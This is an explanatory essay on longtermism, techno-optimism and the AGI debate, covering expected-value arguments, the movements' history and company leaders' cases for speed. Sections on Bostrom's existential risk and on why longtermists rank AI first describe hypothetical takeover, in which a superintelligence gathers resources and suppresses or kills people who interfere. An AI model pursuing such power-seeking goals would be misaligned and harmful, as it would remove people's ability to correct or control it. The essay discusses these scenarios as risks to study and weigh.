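# Longtermism and techno-utopian narratives in the AGI debate: the critique and the replies

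## What longtermism, techno-optimism and AGI mean, and how they came together

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Techno-optimism is the view that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that people should speed it up. Both have shaped the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Many longtermists regard AI as the leading threat to humanity's future this century, while many techno-optimists expect it to bring cures and abundance and see every year of delay as a loss. Critics of both views say that AI already harms people while its builders talk about imagined futures, and that a small, rich group has appointed itself to speak for humanity.

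The argument is hard for outsiders to follow, partly because its terms overlap and partly because many of the participants know each other. Some of them developed the vocabulary together on mailing lists.

### The terms

There is no agreed definition of AGI. Mark Gubrud, who used the phrase in 1997, meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace it in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle. In 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists both in a table of competing definitions. It also cites a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a purely financial test, under which OpenAI achieves AGI only when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in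 profits.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Drawing on psychology, they test for this with ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have overtaken both, so the scores are dated, but they show how much the choice of test matters. A system could in principle do most paid work and still fail this test because it can't store new long-term memories.

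People can agree on what a model does and still disagree on whether it is AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), this happened in 2023, when a research team claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. The same paper describes a Google DeepMind scale that puts frontier language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and what people usually mean by AGI at a higher one. Yet *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that some commercial models are already a kind of AGI, citing the coding ability of her company's model, Claude. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human cognition as a standard altogether, arguing that it is not general in any meaningful way.

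An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term comes from *Existential Risks* (2002) by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford. He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom thought a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not qualify because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential. A superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person, could qualify if its makers gave it the wrong goals. For example, if asked to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn the whole solar system into a calculating device and kill the person who asked.

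Many people use the term more narrowly, to mean only extinction. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, which Émile Torres wrote in 2015 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, treats this narrow sense as the more common one in the literature. A permanent world dictatorship would count under Bostrom's definition but not the narrow one, so two people who quote a figure for "existential risk" may be estimating different things.

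Longtermism has a weak and a strong version. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* bases the general view on three claims: future people matter morally, there could be a very large number of them, and people can act now to affect how well the future goes. The weak version, usually just called longtermism, concludes that the long-term future is *a* key priority, while strong longtermism makes it *the* key priority. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state the strong version as the claim that what matters most about an action is often the difference it makes to the far future.

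Suppose a donor must choose between malaria nets and research against engineered pandemics. A weak longtermist can give serious weight to both this year's malaria deaths and the distant future. A strong longtermist would first ask which gift has the better expected effects over the very long run (say, a thousand years from now and beyond) and would use nearer effects only to choose among the options that do best on that test.

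Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. Its best-known recommendation is malaria nets, which are cheap and reduce deaths. A critical account of EA, published in the British magazine New Humanist in late 2024, explains the movement's central tool, expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. By that measure, a gift with a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives is worth the same as one that is certain to save ten. Longtermism grew out of EA and kept its use of expected value.

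The rationalist community formed around blogs, above all LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members try to notice their own cognitive biases. They also try to state their beliefs as probabilities, such as the percentage chance that AI will kill everyone, and to revise them when new evidence comes in.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed present limits of body, mind and lifespan. One of its older projects is cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) also lists nearer-term means, such as memory drugs and genetic testing of embryos. The idea in it that links transhumanism most directly to AGI comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he reasoned that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines than people can, those machines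 could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Many people now call such a break in history the singularity, though Bostrom notes that transhumanists disagree about whether to expect one.

When an AI might prevent car crashes, a techno-optimist focuses on the deaths that slow approval would allow. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) takes this reasoning furthest and calls for developing AI as fast as possible with little regulation. Guillaume Verdon, one of its founders, wants civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use, and sees AGI as the means. E/acc supporters generally think the risk of extinction is negligible, and that even if it isn't, many AGIs competing in a free market would be safer than central control.

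### How they met

The transhumanist circle is the oldest of these. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Extropianism, More's version of transhumanism, added principles such as "boundless expansion" and, at first, a libertarian distrust of government. The institute held conferences, but Bostrom writes in his history that its mailing list perhaps mattered most, since many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there. The economist Robin Hanson and the futurist Anders Sandberg were regulars on the list, and Yudkowsky argued there too.

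Bostrom also wrote to the list. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, a message that seems to date from October 1997, he objected to any definition of transhumanism loose enough to include religious believers in an afterlife. He wanted a general word for "people who think *like us*", whether or not they were extropians. The following year he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make the movement academically respectable.

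Nick Bostrom published a paper on existential risks in 2002, and in 2003 he estimated how many future lives were at stake. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, partly to study such risks, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. Effective altruism also began in Oxford. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can there in 2009, asking members to pledge part of their income to effective charities. The name "effective altruism" followed in 2011. MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017. He first defined it in the strong sense, but later used the word on its own for the weaker claim, largely because he expected far more people to accept that one.

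The AGI companies came out of overlapping communities. Shane Legg, who had helped bring the term "artificial general intelligence" into use, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with AGI as its stated focus. In 2021, former OpenAI staff, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic with an emphasis on safety. According to New Humanist, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's later company xAI all have strong ties to effective altruism and longtermism. At least some of these firms do have personal and financial links to those movements, but such links are not enough to establish why a company builds what it builds.

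Two books introduced longtermism to general readers: Ord's *The Precipice* in 2020 and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* in 2022. MacAskill had earlier persuaded Sam Bankman-Fried, then a student, to earn a fortune and give it away. Bankman-Fried became a major funder of effective altruist causes through his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. FTX declared bankruptcy in November 2022, months after MacAskill's book came out, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) had appeared in May 2022, in a newsletter by four pseudonymous writers.

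The argument became public in 2023. That March, after ChatGPT made language models famous, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The investor Marc Andreessen responded to this caution in October with his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In April 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres, by then a former longtermist, published their paper on TESCREAL, an acronym that groups together transhumanism, longtermism and five related movements. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's chief executive,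 Dario Amodei, had published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged AI companies to coordinate their pace.

### Four groups, and the people who straddle them

Longtermists such as Ord, MacAskill and Hilary Greaves argue that protecting the long-run future deserves far more effort than it gets. They mostly urge caution on AI, and some have called for a pause, but few want to abandon AGI permanently, because a safe version could help bring about the future they hope for.

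Accelerationists such as Verdon and Andreessen want AGI soon. They see the larger danger in regulation and delay.

Critics from AI ethics and the social sciences look first at who is speaking and who benefits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the pursuit of AGI gives researchers a false sense of agreement, hides political choices behind technical language and excludes people from setting goals. They would replace the single goal of AGI with many specific ones. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines two essays that present AGI as the next step in a long human progression. It argues that particular firms and investors chose to build AGI, and that talk of historical destiny hides who made those choices. Close reading of this sort is good evidence about rhetoric, but it cannot show whether AGI is near or dangerous, and not all of these critics take a position on that.

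The remaining group consists of philosophers who accept longtermism's questions about future people, probabilities and priorities but dispute its premises or calculations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that many longtermists name AI as the century's leading existential risk, so if the main arguments for that risk are weak, part of the case for longtermism weakens too, and poverty, global health and climate change become relatively better causes. Some of this criticism comes from inside institutions that study longtermism. David Thorstad, one of the sceptics, has been an affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford.

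Many people fit none of the four neatly. Someone who gives AGI a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone by 2050 need not be a longtermist to want it stopped, since the dead would include about eight billion people alive today. An effective altruist may give only to malaria charities, and the Centre for Effective Altruism told New Humanist that EA and longtermism are best treated as separate philosophies. *Against longtermism* (2020), a blog essay, goes further and tries to protect EA from longtermism, warning that anyone willing to manipulate the numbers could use longtermist reasoning to defund any charity. Bostrom helped to organise the transhumanists and also named the risk that worries their opponents.

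Longtermism can support either faster or slower AGI development. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, points out that it can motivate warnings about existential risk or present AGI as something humanity's long-term future requires. Writers on the subject also use the term loosely. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes Andreessen's case for speed as a longtermist obligation, although the deaths he wants AI to prevent, such as those from car crashes and pandemics, are mostly near-term. His argument is not longtermist in the philosophers' sense, so a reply to longtermism would not address it.

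Five disputes divide these people, and a person's answer to one does not fix the answer to the next:

1. Longtermists and their critics disagree about how much the interests of people who may live in the far future should weigh against those of people alive now.
2. They disagree about whether the danger from AGI is speculative, and about whether anyone has to accept longtermism in order to worry about it.
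3. Some critics hold that talk of extinction draws attention, money or regulation away from the harms AI already causes, and existential-risk researchers deny it.
4. Observers of the industry differ over whether belief, money or rivalry does most to drive the race to AGI.
5. All sides contest who should decide which future AI developers build towards.

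## The longtermist case for putting extinction risk first

Longtermism's three premises are that future people matter as much as people alive today, that there may be very many of them, and that people can act now to affect their lives. None of these is about AI. Longtermists come to AI when they look for something people could do now that would have lasting effects, and many of them conclude that preventing an AI catastrophe is the best candidate.

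### The premises

*Strong longtermism is simply correct*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a standard example to argue that future people count as much as people alive today. Someone leaves a shard of glass on the ground, and a child later steps on it. The cut matters about equally whether the child is alive today or born a hundred years from now.

Economists use the term "pure time preference" for counting welfare for less just because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) concede that their argument fails at even a modest positive rate, but reply that almost all moral philosophers reject pure time preference. Economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that the paper cites, 38% endorsed a zero rate.

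The number of future people depends mostly on whether humanity leaves Earth. If humanity stays and survives for a million years, with ten billion lives per century, there will be 10^14 (a hundred trillion) future lives. Settling the solar system would raise the number to 10^27, and settling the Milky Way to 10^36. If conscious minds can run on computers, which Greaves and MacAskill think plausible, the Milky Way figure becomes 10^45.

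They then weight the scenarios by probability, and the largest ones make up almost all of the expected total, however likely the smaller ones are. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives. Their main estimate is 10^24, which they consider low. To avoid resting the case only on tiny chances of speculative futures, they also test it with 10^18 and with a "restricted" estimate of 10^14, which gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds.

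Greaves and MacAskill argue that people alive today can affect the very distant future by changing the odds that the world enters a persistent state, a condition that it stays in for a very long time once it gets there. They are responding to sceptics who accept the case so far but doubt that anyone alive can do much about the year 10,000, since the effects of most good deeds probably fade. Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve twice. Survival is another, if humanity can expect a long future. While both are still possible, anything that shifts the odds between them has a lasting effect.

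### Bostrom's arithmetic

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives go unlived for every second that humanity delays settling space. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, holds 10^13 stars. He also assumes that a computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second and that a human mind needs about 10^17. One star could then run 10^25 minds, and the supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10^38 lives go unlived. A century has roughly 3 billion seconds, so about 3 × 10^28 lives are lost each second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

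Bostrom gives a lower figure for readers who doubt that a computer could be conscious. Ten billion biological people around each star would total 10^23 people, for a loss of more than 10^13 (ten trillion) lives per second. Both results follow from the inputs, but these come from speculative engineering, and the one for computing power comes from an unpublished manuscript. Bostrom thinks the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge.

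Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of welfare, should put safety first, because extinction would lose the whole future while delay would lose only a little of it. Some accelerationists use the same considerations to argue for building technology as fast as possible.

Suppose a settled civilisation would last a billion years. A delay of 10 million years loses 1% of that time, and raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point gains at least as much. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom considers the percentage point worth more than 10 million years of delay. Realistic delays last years or decades, so even a very small net gain in safety would justify them. Other dangers humanity would face while waiting, such as nuclear war, count against that gain.

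Bostrom accepted that people could disagree if they held a person-affecting view, which judges an outcome only by how good or bad it is for people who exist or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from the lives of the six billion people alive when he wrote. He ranked this with world poverty and disease as a very important problem but not a dominant one. He added that if some people already alive might survive to enjoy a settled universe, they would have a reason to want faster technological progress, so that it came before they died of old age. The case for putting safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict therefore depends on counting people who do not yet exist.

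Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom calculated a very large number of potential future lives even if humanity never leaves Earth. He also quoted a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only extinction also ends the rest of human history.

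Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it will hold 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. One millionth of one percentage point is 10^-8, and 10^16 lives multiplied by 10^-8 is 10^8, so reducing existential risk by that amount is worth as much as saving 100 million lives.

That calculation is correct, but another in the same paper contains a slip. Bostrom takes 10^52 possible digital lives, gives the figure a 1% chance of being right, and multiplies by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-20. The product is 10^30 lives, but Bostrom gives it as a hundred billion times a billion, which is 10^20. The slip understates his case by a factor of ten billion but doesn't change his conclusion, and very few errors would with inputs this large. Thorstad disputes the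 inputs in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill present the argument as a comparison of ways a donor could spend $100. Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, or about 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill count only the nets' near-term benefit and compare it with the expected long-term benefit of other ways to spend the money. The table gives expected lives saved per $100, or the equivalent in value.

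| Use of $100 | If 10^24 future lives | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Malaria nets (near-term benefit) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The AI row assumes a 0.1% chance, over the coming century, of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of carefully chosen spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. The 0.1% figure is deliberately low. The paper reports that expert judgement tends to fall between 1% and 10%, with a median of 5% in a survey of 352 AI researchers. Under these assumptions, $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing such a catastrophe. A hundred dollars is a ten-millionth of that sum, so it buys a one-in-a-trillion chance. If the future would otherwise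 hold 10^24 lives, that $100 saves a trillion lives in expectation.

The right-hand column matters most to anyone who doubts space settlement and digital minds. In that column, pandemic work ranks slightly below malaria nets and asteroid detection far below them. Only AI safety work ranks above the nets, by a factor of 4,000, but its estimate has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids, but nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence to guide them.

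They say a sceptic could instead believe that there will be only 10^14 future people, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that a billion dollars removes only 0.001% of that chance. On those assumptions, $100 spent on reducing the risk saves 0.001 lives, fewer than the same money would save if spent on nets. They call this combination of beliefs unreasonable, but note that the issue is contentious. A reader who thinks that safety research achieves almost nothing, or that it speeds up dangerous systems, would not find it so unreasonable.

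### Why AI leads the list

Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways AI could permanently set the course of the future. In a takeover, a machine that has improved itself far beyond human ability gathers resources for its own goals and removes or permanently suppresses the people who might interfere. In what they call entrenchment, an authoritarian state builds such a machine first and uses it to dominate the world. The state's leader could hand control to an AI with the same goals before dying, and the regime might then last as long as civilisation does.

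Either outcome could leave a very large population in existence, perhaps made up mostly of AIs. This lets the argument avoid a dispute in population ethics. Someone with a person-affecting view may deny that extinction wrongs the people it prevents from existing, but most versions of that view still allow that, if a large population will exist either way, it is better for those lives to go well. For someone who thinks the future will contain more misery than happiness, preventing extinction would be a mistake, but improving a future that will happen anyway would not. Greaves and MacAskill therefore rely on AI to support their claim that the case holds under several moral theories, as well as for its large numbers. The argument is less protected from these objections if the AI catastrophe is simply extinction.

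In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six. He rates nuclear war and climate change at about one in a thousand each, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). He puts AI at one in ten, by far the largest single risk on his list. These are one person's careful judgements, and there is no record of past existential catastrophes to check them against.

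*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord as saying he focuses on an AI seizing control of the future because he finds it the most plausible existential risk from AI. Ord also writes that the builders may not be trying to give such a system human values, since they may want to win wars or maximise profits.

The last part of the case for prioritizing AI risk is that it is neglected. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, they knew of only one major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, Open Philanthropy, which was spending under $30 million a year on it as of 2020. The first money spent on a problem usually does the most good, so their estimate of what a billion dollars achieves should fall as spending rises.

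### From what is better to what people ought to do

The argument so far concerns which outcomes are better. Many moral theories allow people to favour their own children, or to spend money on themselves, even when something else would do more good. Others forbid certain acts whatever the benefit. Someone who holds such a theory could agree that AI safety has the highest expected value and still think they have no duty to fund it.

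Greaves and MacAskill reply that any plausible moral theory becomes more demanding as the stakes rise. In wartime, for example, most people accept that they may have to give up luxuries or live apart from their families. They conclude that a person ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, doing so violates no serious moral constraint and the personal sacrifice is fairly minor. They think a donor who has already set money aside for charity meets these conditions, because sending the money to a different charity breaks no promise and need not cost her anything extra.

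Some philosophers object that tiny benefits to each of a vast number of people can't add up to a duty. The two authors answer with the examples of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War and a citizen deciding whether to vote. Each makes almost no difference to any particular person, but in at least some such cases there is clearly a duty to act. The authors also report a good reply from an anonymous referee, that nobody in these cases gives up the chance to save many identified people, while spending on the far future instead of the present may require giving up that chance.

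They acknowledge that their argument could fail because of its cost-effectiveness figures, the difficulty of foreseeing distant effects, or what philosophers call fanaticism, a willingness to give up guaranteed benefits for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Their example is a choice between certainly saving a thousand people and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but if it is chosen, the thousand people will almost certainly die.

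They don't think that society faces odds like these, because a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe is larger than risks that cyclists wear helmets to avoid. They are less sure about individuals. A $10,000 share of a $1 billion programme buys a chance of one in ten billion. (The paper attaches that figure to a $10 billion programme, which would make the chance ten times smaller.)

### From surviving to flourishing

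*The case for reducing existential risks*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity close to effective altruism, sums up its practical advice as "our first priority should be to survive." MacAskill (2025) has since argued that this is too narrow. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the first essay in a series for the research organisation Forethought, he treats work on making a surviving civilisation much better as roughly as important as work on making sure it survives.

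Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) models the expected value of the future as roughly Surviving, the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, multiplied by Flourishing, the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. For example, if Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10% of the best achievable, the future is worth 8% of what it could be. Removing every existential risk would raise that to 10%, while doubling Flourishing would raise it to 16%.

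The result depends heavily on the low figure for Flourishing. If a surviving civilisation would probably reach 90% of its potential, there would be little to gain from improving it further, and survival would come first again. MacAskill writes in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that if humanity survives, the future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been. That depends on what the best futures contain, which people with different values will judge differently. He also concedes that flourishing is probably harder to influence than survival.

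Bostrom's 2013 paper set a precedent for this idea by counting a "flawed realisation" as an existential catastrophe. One of his examples is a wealthy civilisation of machines with no conscious experience. MacAskill differs from Bostrom in giving the quality of the future a priority close to that of survival, even where nothing resembling a catastrophe has happened.

Philosophers have also examined the scope of longtermism. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), published by Oxford University Press, includes both supporters and critics and covers how far anyone can predict or control the distant future. In one chapter, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish less than many longtermists believe. Those arguments support a minimal form, on which a few kinds of present spending have very high value for the far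 future. An expansive form would make the far future decisive in nearly all choices, even after society had invested heavily in it. Greaves and Tarsney leave open which form is more plausible.

### The safeguards

A theory that puts this much value on the future seems able to justify almost anything in the present. Longtermists' most general reply appeals to moral uncertainty. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might be wrong about what is valuable and choose badly. He concludes that humanity should keep its options open and become wiser before committing to a particular future. He calls his own principle, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb at best, because there are other moral ends.

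In *The Precipice*, Ord applies the same idea to a whole civilisation in his proposal for a "long reflection". Once humanity had made itself safe, it would take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future would be best, and put off irreversible steps such as large-scale space settlement until then.

Side constraints are moral limits on what a person may do to others, even for a good end. Greaves and MacAskill test them by asking whether strong longtermism would justify the guillotine if the Terror of the French Revolution helped to bring about liberal democracy. They say no, because prohibitions on serious harm may be absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar benefit. France, for example, could have become a democracy without the Terror. But the words "nearly" and "almost" allow exceptions, and the expected benefits in this theory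 are large enough that someone could claim one.

Bostrom also warned that people could exploit speculative risks to excuse aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or restrictions on civil liberties. In the same paper, he suggested that some future threats might require every state to monitor and regulate each significant group or individual within its territory.

Longtermists can also divide resources among causes. Open Philanthropy, for instance, has looked hard for the best ways to help people in the short term while also funding work on AI. This is partly because of diminishing returns. Once a cause's best opportunities are funded, the next dollar may do more elsewhere. The $100 comparison therefore describes spending at the margin and can't show how to split a whole budget. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already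 spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

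## The techno-optimist case for building AGI quickly

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom put safety ahead of speed because he counted people who do not yet exist. The usual public case for speed is based instead on the needs of people alive today. Many are ill or poor, all will die, and each year without AGI may leave some without help it could have given.

This argument is often confused with two others. Some accelerationists want intelligence to spread through the universe, whatever it is made of, and a few AI researchers would welcome machines as humanity's successors. Those arguments need quite different premises, because wanting AGI to cure a parent's cancer is no reason to want machines to replace people.

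### Lives lost to delay

Marc Andreessen based his case for AI on its benefits to people alive today in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay his firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He cited research linking higher intelligence to better health, higher income and longer life. He expected AI to improve all three by, in effect, making everyone more intelligent, and he called its spread a moral obligation. He made the argument more strongly that October in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), writing that any slowing of AI will cause deaths and that letting people die by holding it back is "a form of murder".

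The research on intelligence compares people with other people, so it doesn't show that access to a clever machine has the same effect as being clever. The murder charge would also apply to a regulator who spends a year testing a drug while some patients die waiting, even though the testing may save more people by catching a drug that kills. Whether a delay is justified depends on how many lives are lost and saved, and Andreessen gives no estimate of either for AI.

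A common objection is that inventing a cure doesn't deliver it to the people who need it. Andreessen answers that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible, up to all eight billion. Cars, mobile phones and search engines spread this way, and by 2023 companies were already giving away good chatbots. In the manifesto he also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates.

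That estimate covers how much of the value goes to everyone else, but not who gets it. Andreessen himself lists health care among the sectors that most resist new technology, which is a problem for an argument that depends so much on curing disease. He blames government intervention, but even if he is right, faster invention would not remove that intervention.

He makes a similar argument about jobs. Machines make workers more productive, which lowers prices, and people spend the savings on other things, which creates new work. He also relies on comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is best at everything still gains by leaving some tasks to others. By this principle, people would still have something to sell, but it might not pay enough to live on.

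Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error", because AI is code that people own and control, and it isn't alive. Most of the people he is answering agree that it isn't alive, but neither is a chess program, which still plays to win. They fear a far more capable system that pursues a harmful goal as persistently. Andreessen does accept that criminals and hostile states will misuse AI, and would respond with existing laws and defensive AI. He thinks the greatest risk is that China takes the lead, so he argues for developing AI faster.

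Andreessen's manifesto presents techno-optimism as a material philosophy rather than a political one. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) disputes this, and Andreessen's attacks on central planning and regulation are hard to read as anything but political. Andreessen also lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as labels for what he describes as a six-decade campaign against technology, so he counts both longtermists and their critics in AI ethics as enemies.

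### What the companies promise

The heads of two leading AI companies have published versions of this case. In *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which points to the early 2030s. He promised a personal team of AI experts for everyone, tutors for children and, eventually, a repaired climate and a space colony. He mainly called for more chips and energy. He warned that without them, AI would be scarce, countries would fight over it and mostly the rich would use it.

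In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started". He expected systems that produce novel insights in 2026, perhaps useful robots in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. He also expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, though TechRadar quotes his reassurance that "we'll all get better stuff". In another post that year, which PC Gamer reported, he wrote that within a decade everyone on Earth might be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today.

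Altman wants developers to solve alignment first, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. He then wants them to make superintelligence cheap and keep any one person, company or country from controlling too much of it. He leaves open who would enforce that and how people without jobs would get an income. He hopes people in a much richer world will be able to consider policies that seem impossible now.

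Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) dismissed the essay as a claim that AI is all upside. That is a little unfair, since the essay lists alignment as a problem to solve first. But even *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from a sympathetic, pro-growth newsletter, asked whether the timeline was too short and noted that Altman has a stake in the matter.

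Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the most detailed account in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He thought that "powerful AI", which he likened to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström sums up the essay's central idea as a century of scientific progress in a decade. In biology, Amodei expected 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten, enough to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan.

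Amodei says more than Altman about politics. He was less confident that AI could end poverty than that it could invent cures, because economies depend on human institutions. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, and wanted democratic countries to gain and keep a lead in AI. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* covers the dangers, including misalignment, misuse and concentrated power. Häggström complained that Amodei still insisted on pressing ahead with more capable systems, but that was before Amodei called on companies to coordinate their pace.

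### The price of a year

About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If AGI ended all deaths on the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean about 62 million more deaths among people alive today, or about 0.75% of them. Raising the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points would cause about the same number of deaths among them in expectation. So people alive today would gain from waiting a year for safety work only if that work lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 points.

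The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Extinction risk equal in cost to a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AGI ends all deaths, and only living people count | 0.75 points |
| AGI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.075 points |
| AGI prevents all deaths for a time, but each person saved gains only ten years | 0.19 points |
| AGI ends all deaths, and ten billion future people count too | 0.34 points |
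| AGI ends all deaths, and 10^14 future people count too | 0.00006 points |

The ten-year row compares years of life instead of deaths. Many people who die are old, so a cure that did not also reverse ageing might give them another ten years, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. The last row uses the lowest of the three estimates of future lives that Greaves and MacAskill tested. With that estimate, almost any real gain in safety justifies waiting a year.

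Delay would do more harm if AGI improved people's lives as well as lengthening them, or if it could prevent a pandemic or war that would otherwise happen during the delay. Even if the benefits took ten years to reach people, a year's delay would still push all of them back by a year. This reply to the distribution objection works when people lack the benefits because the technology hasn't been invented. If a clinic has no staff or money, an earlier cure may sit unused for longer.

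### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) builds a fuller version of this calculation. This time he asks only what would be best for people already alive and leaves future generations for later work. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition.

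In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it now has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be about 33%.

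Bostrom then lets the risk fall while people wait. It starts at *p*₀, and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate *r*. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. The wait that gives the highest life expectancy, in years, is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

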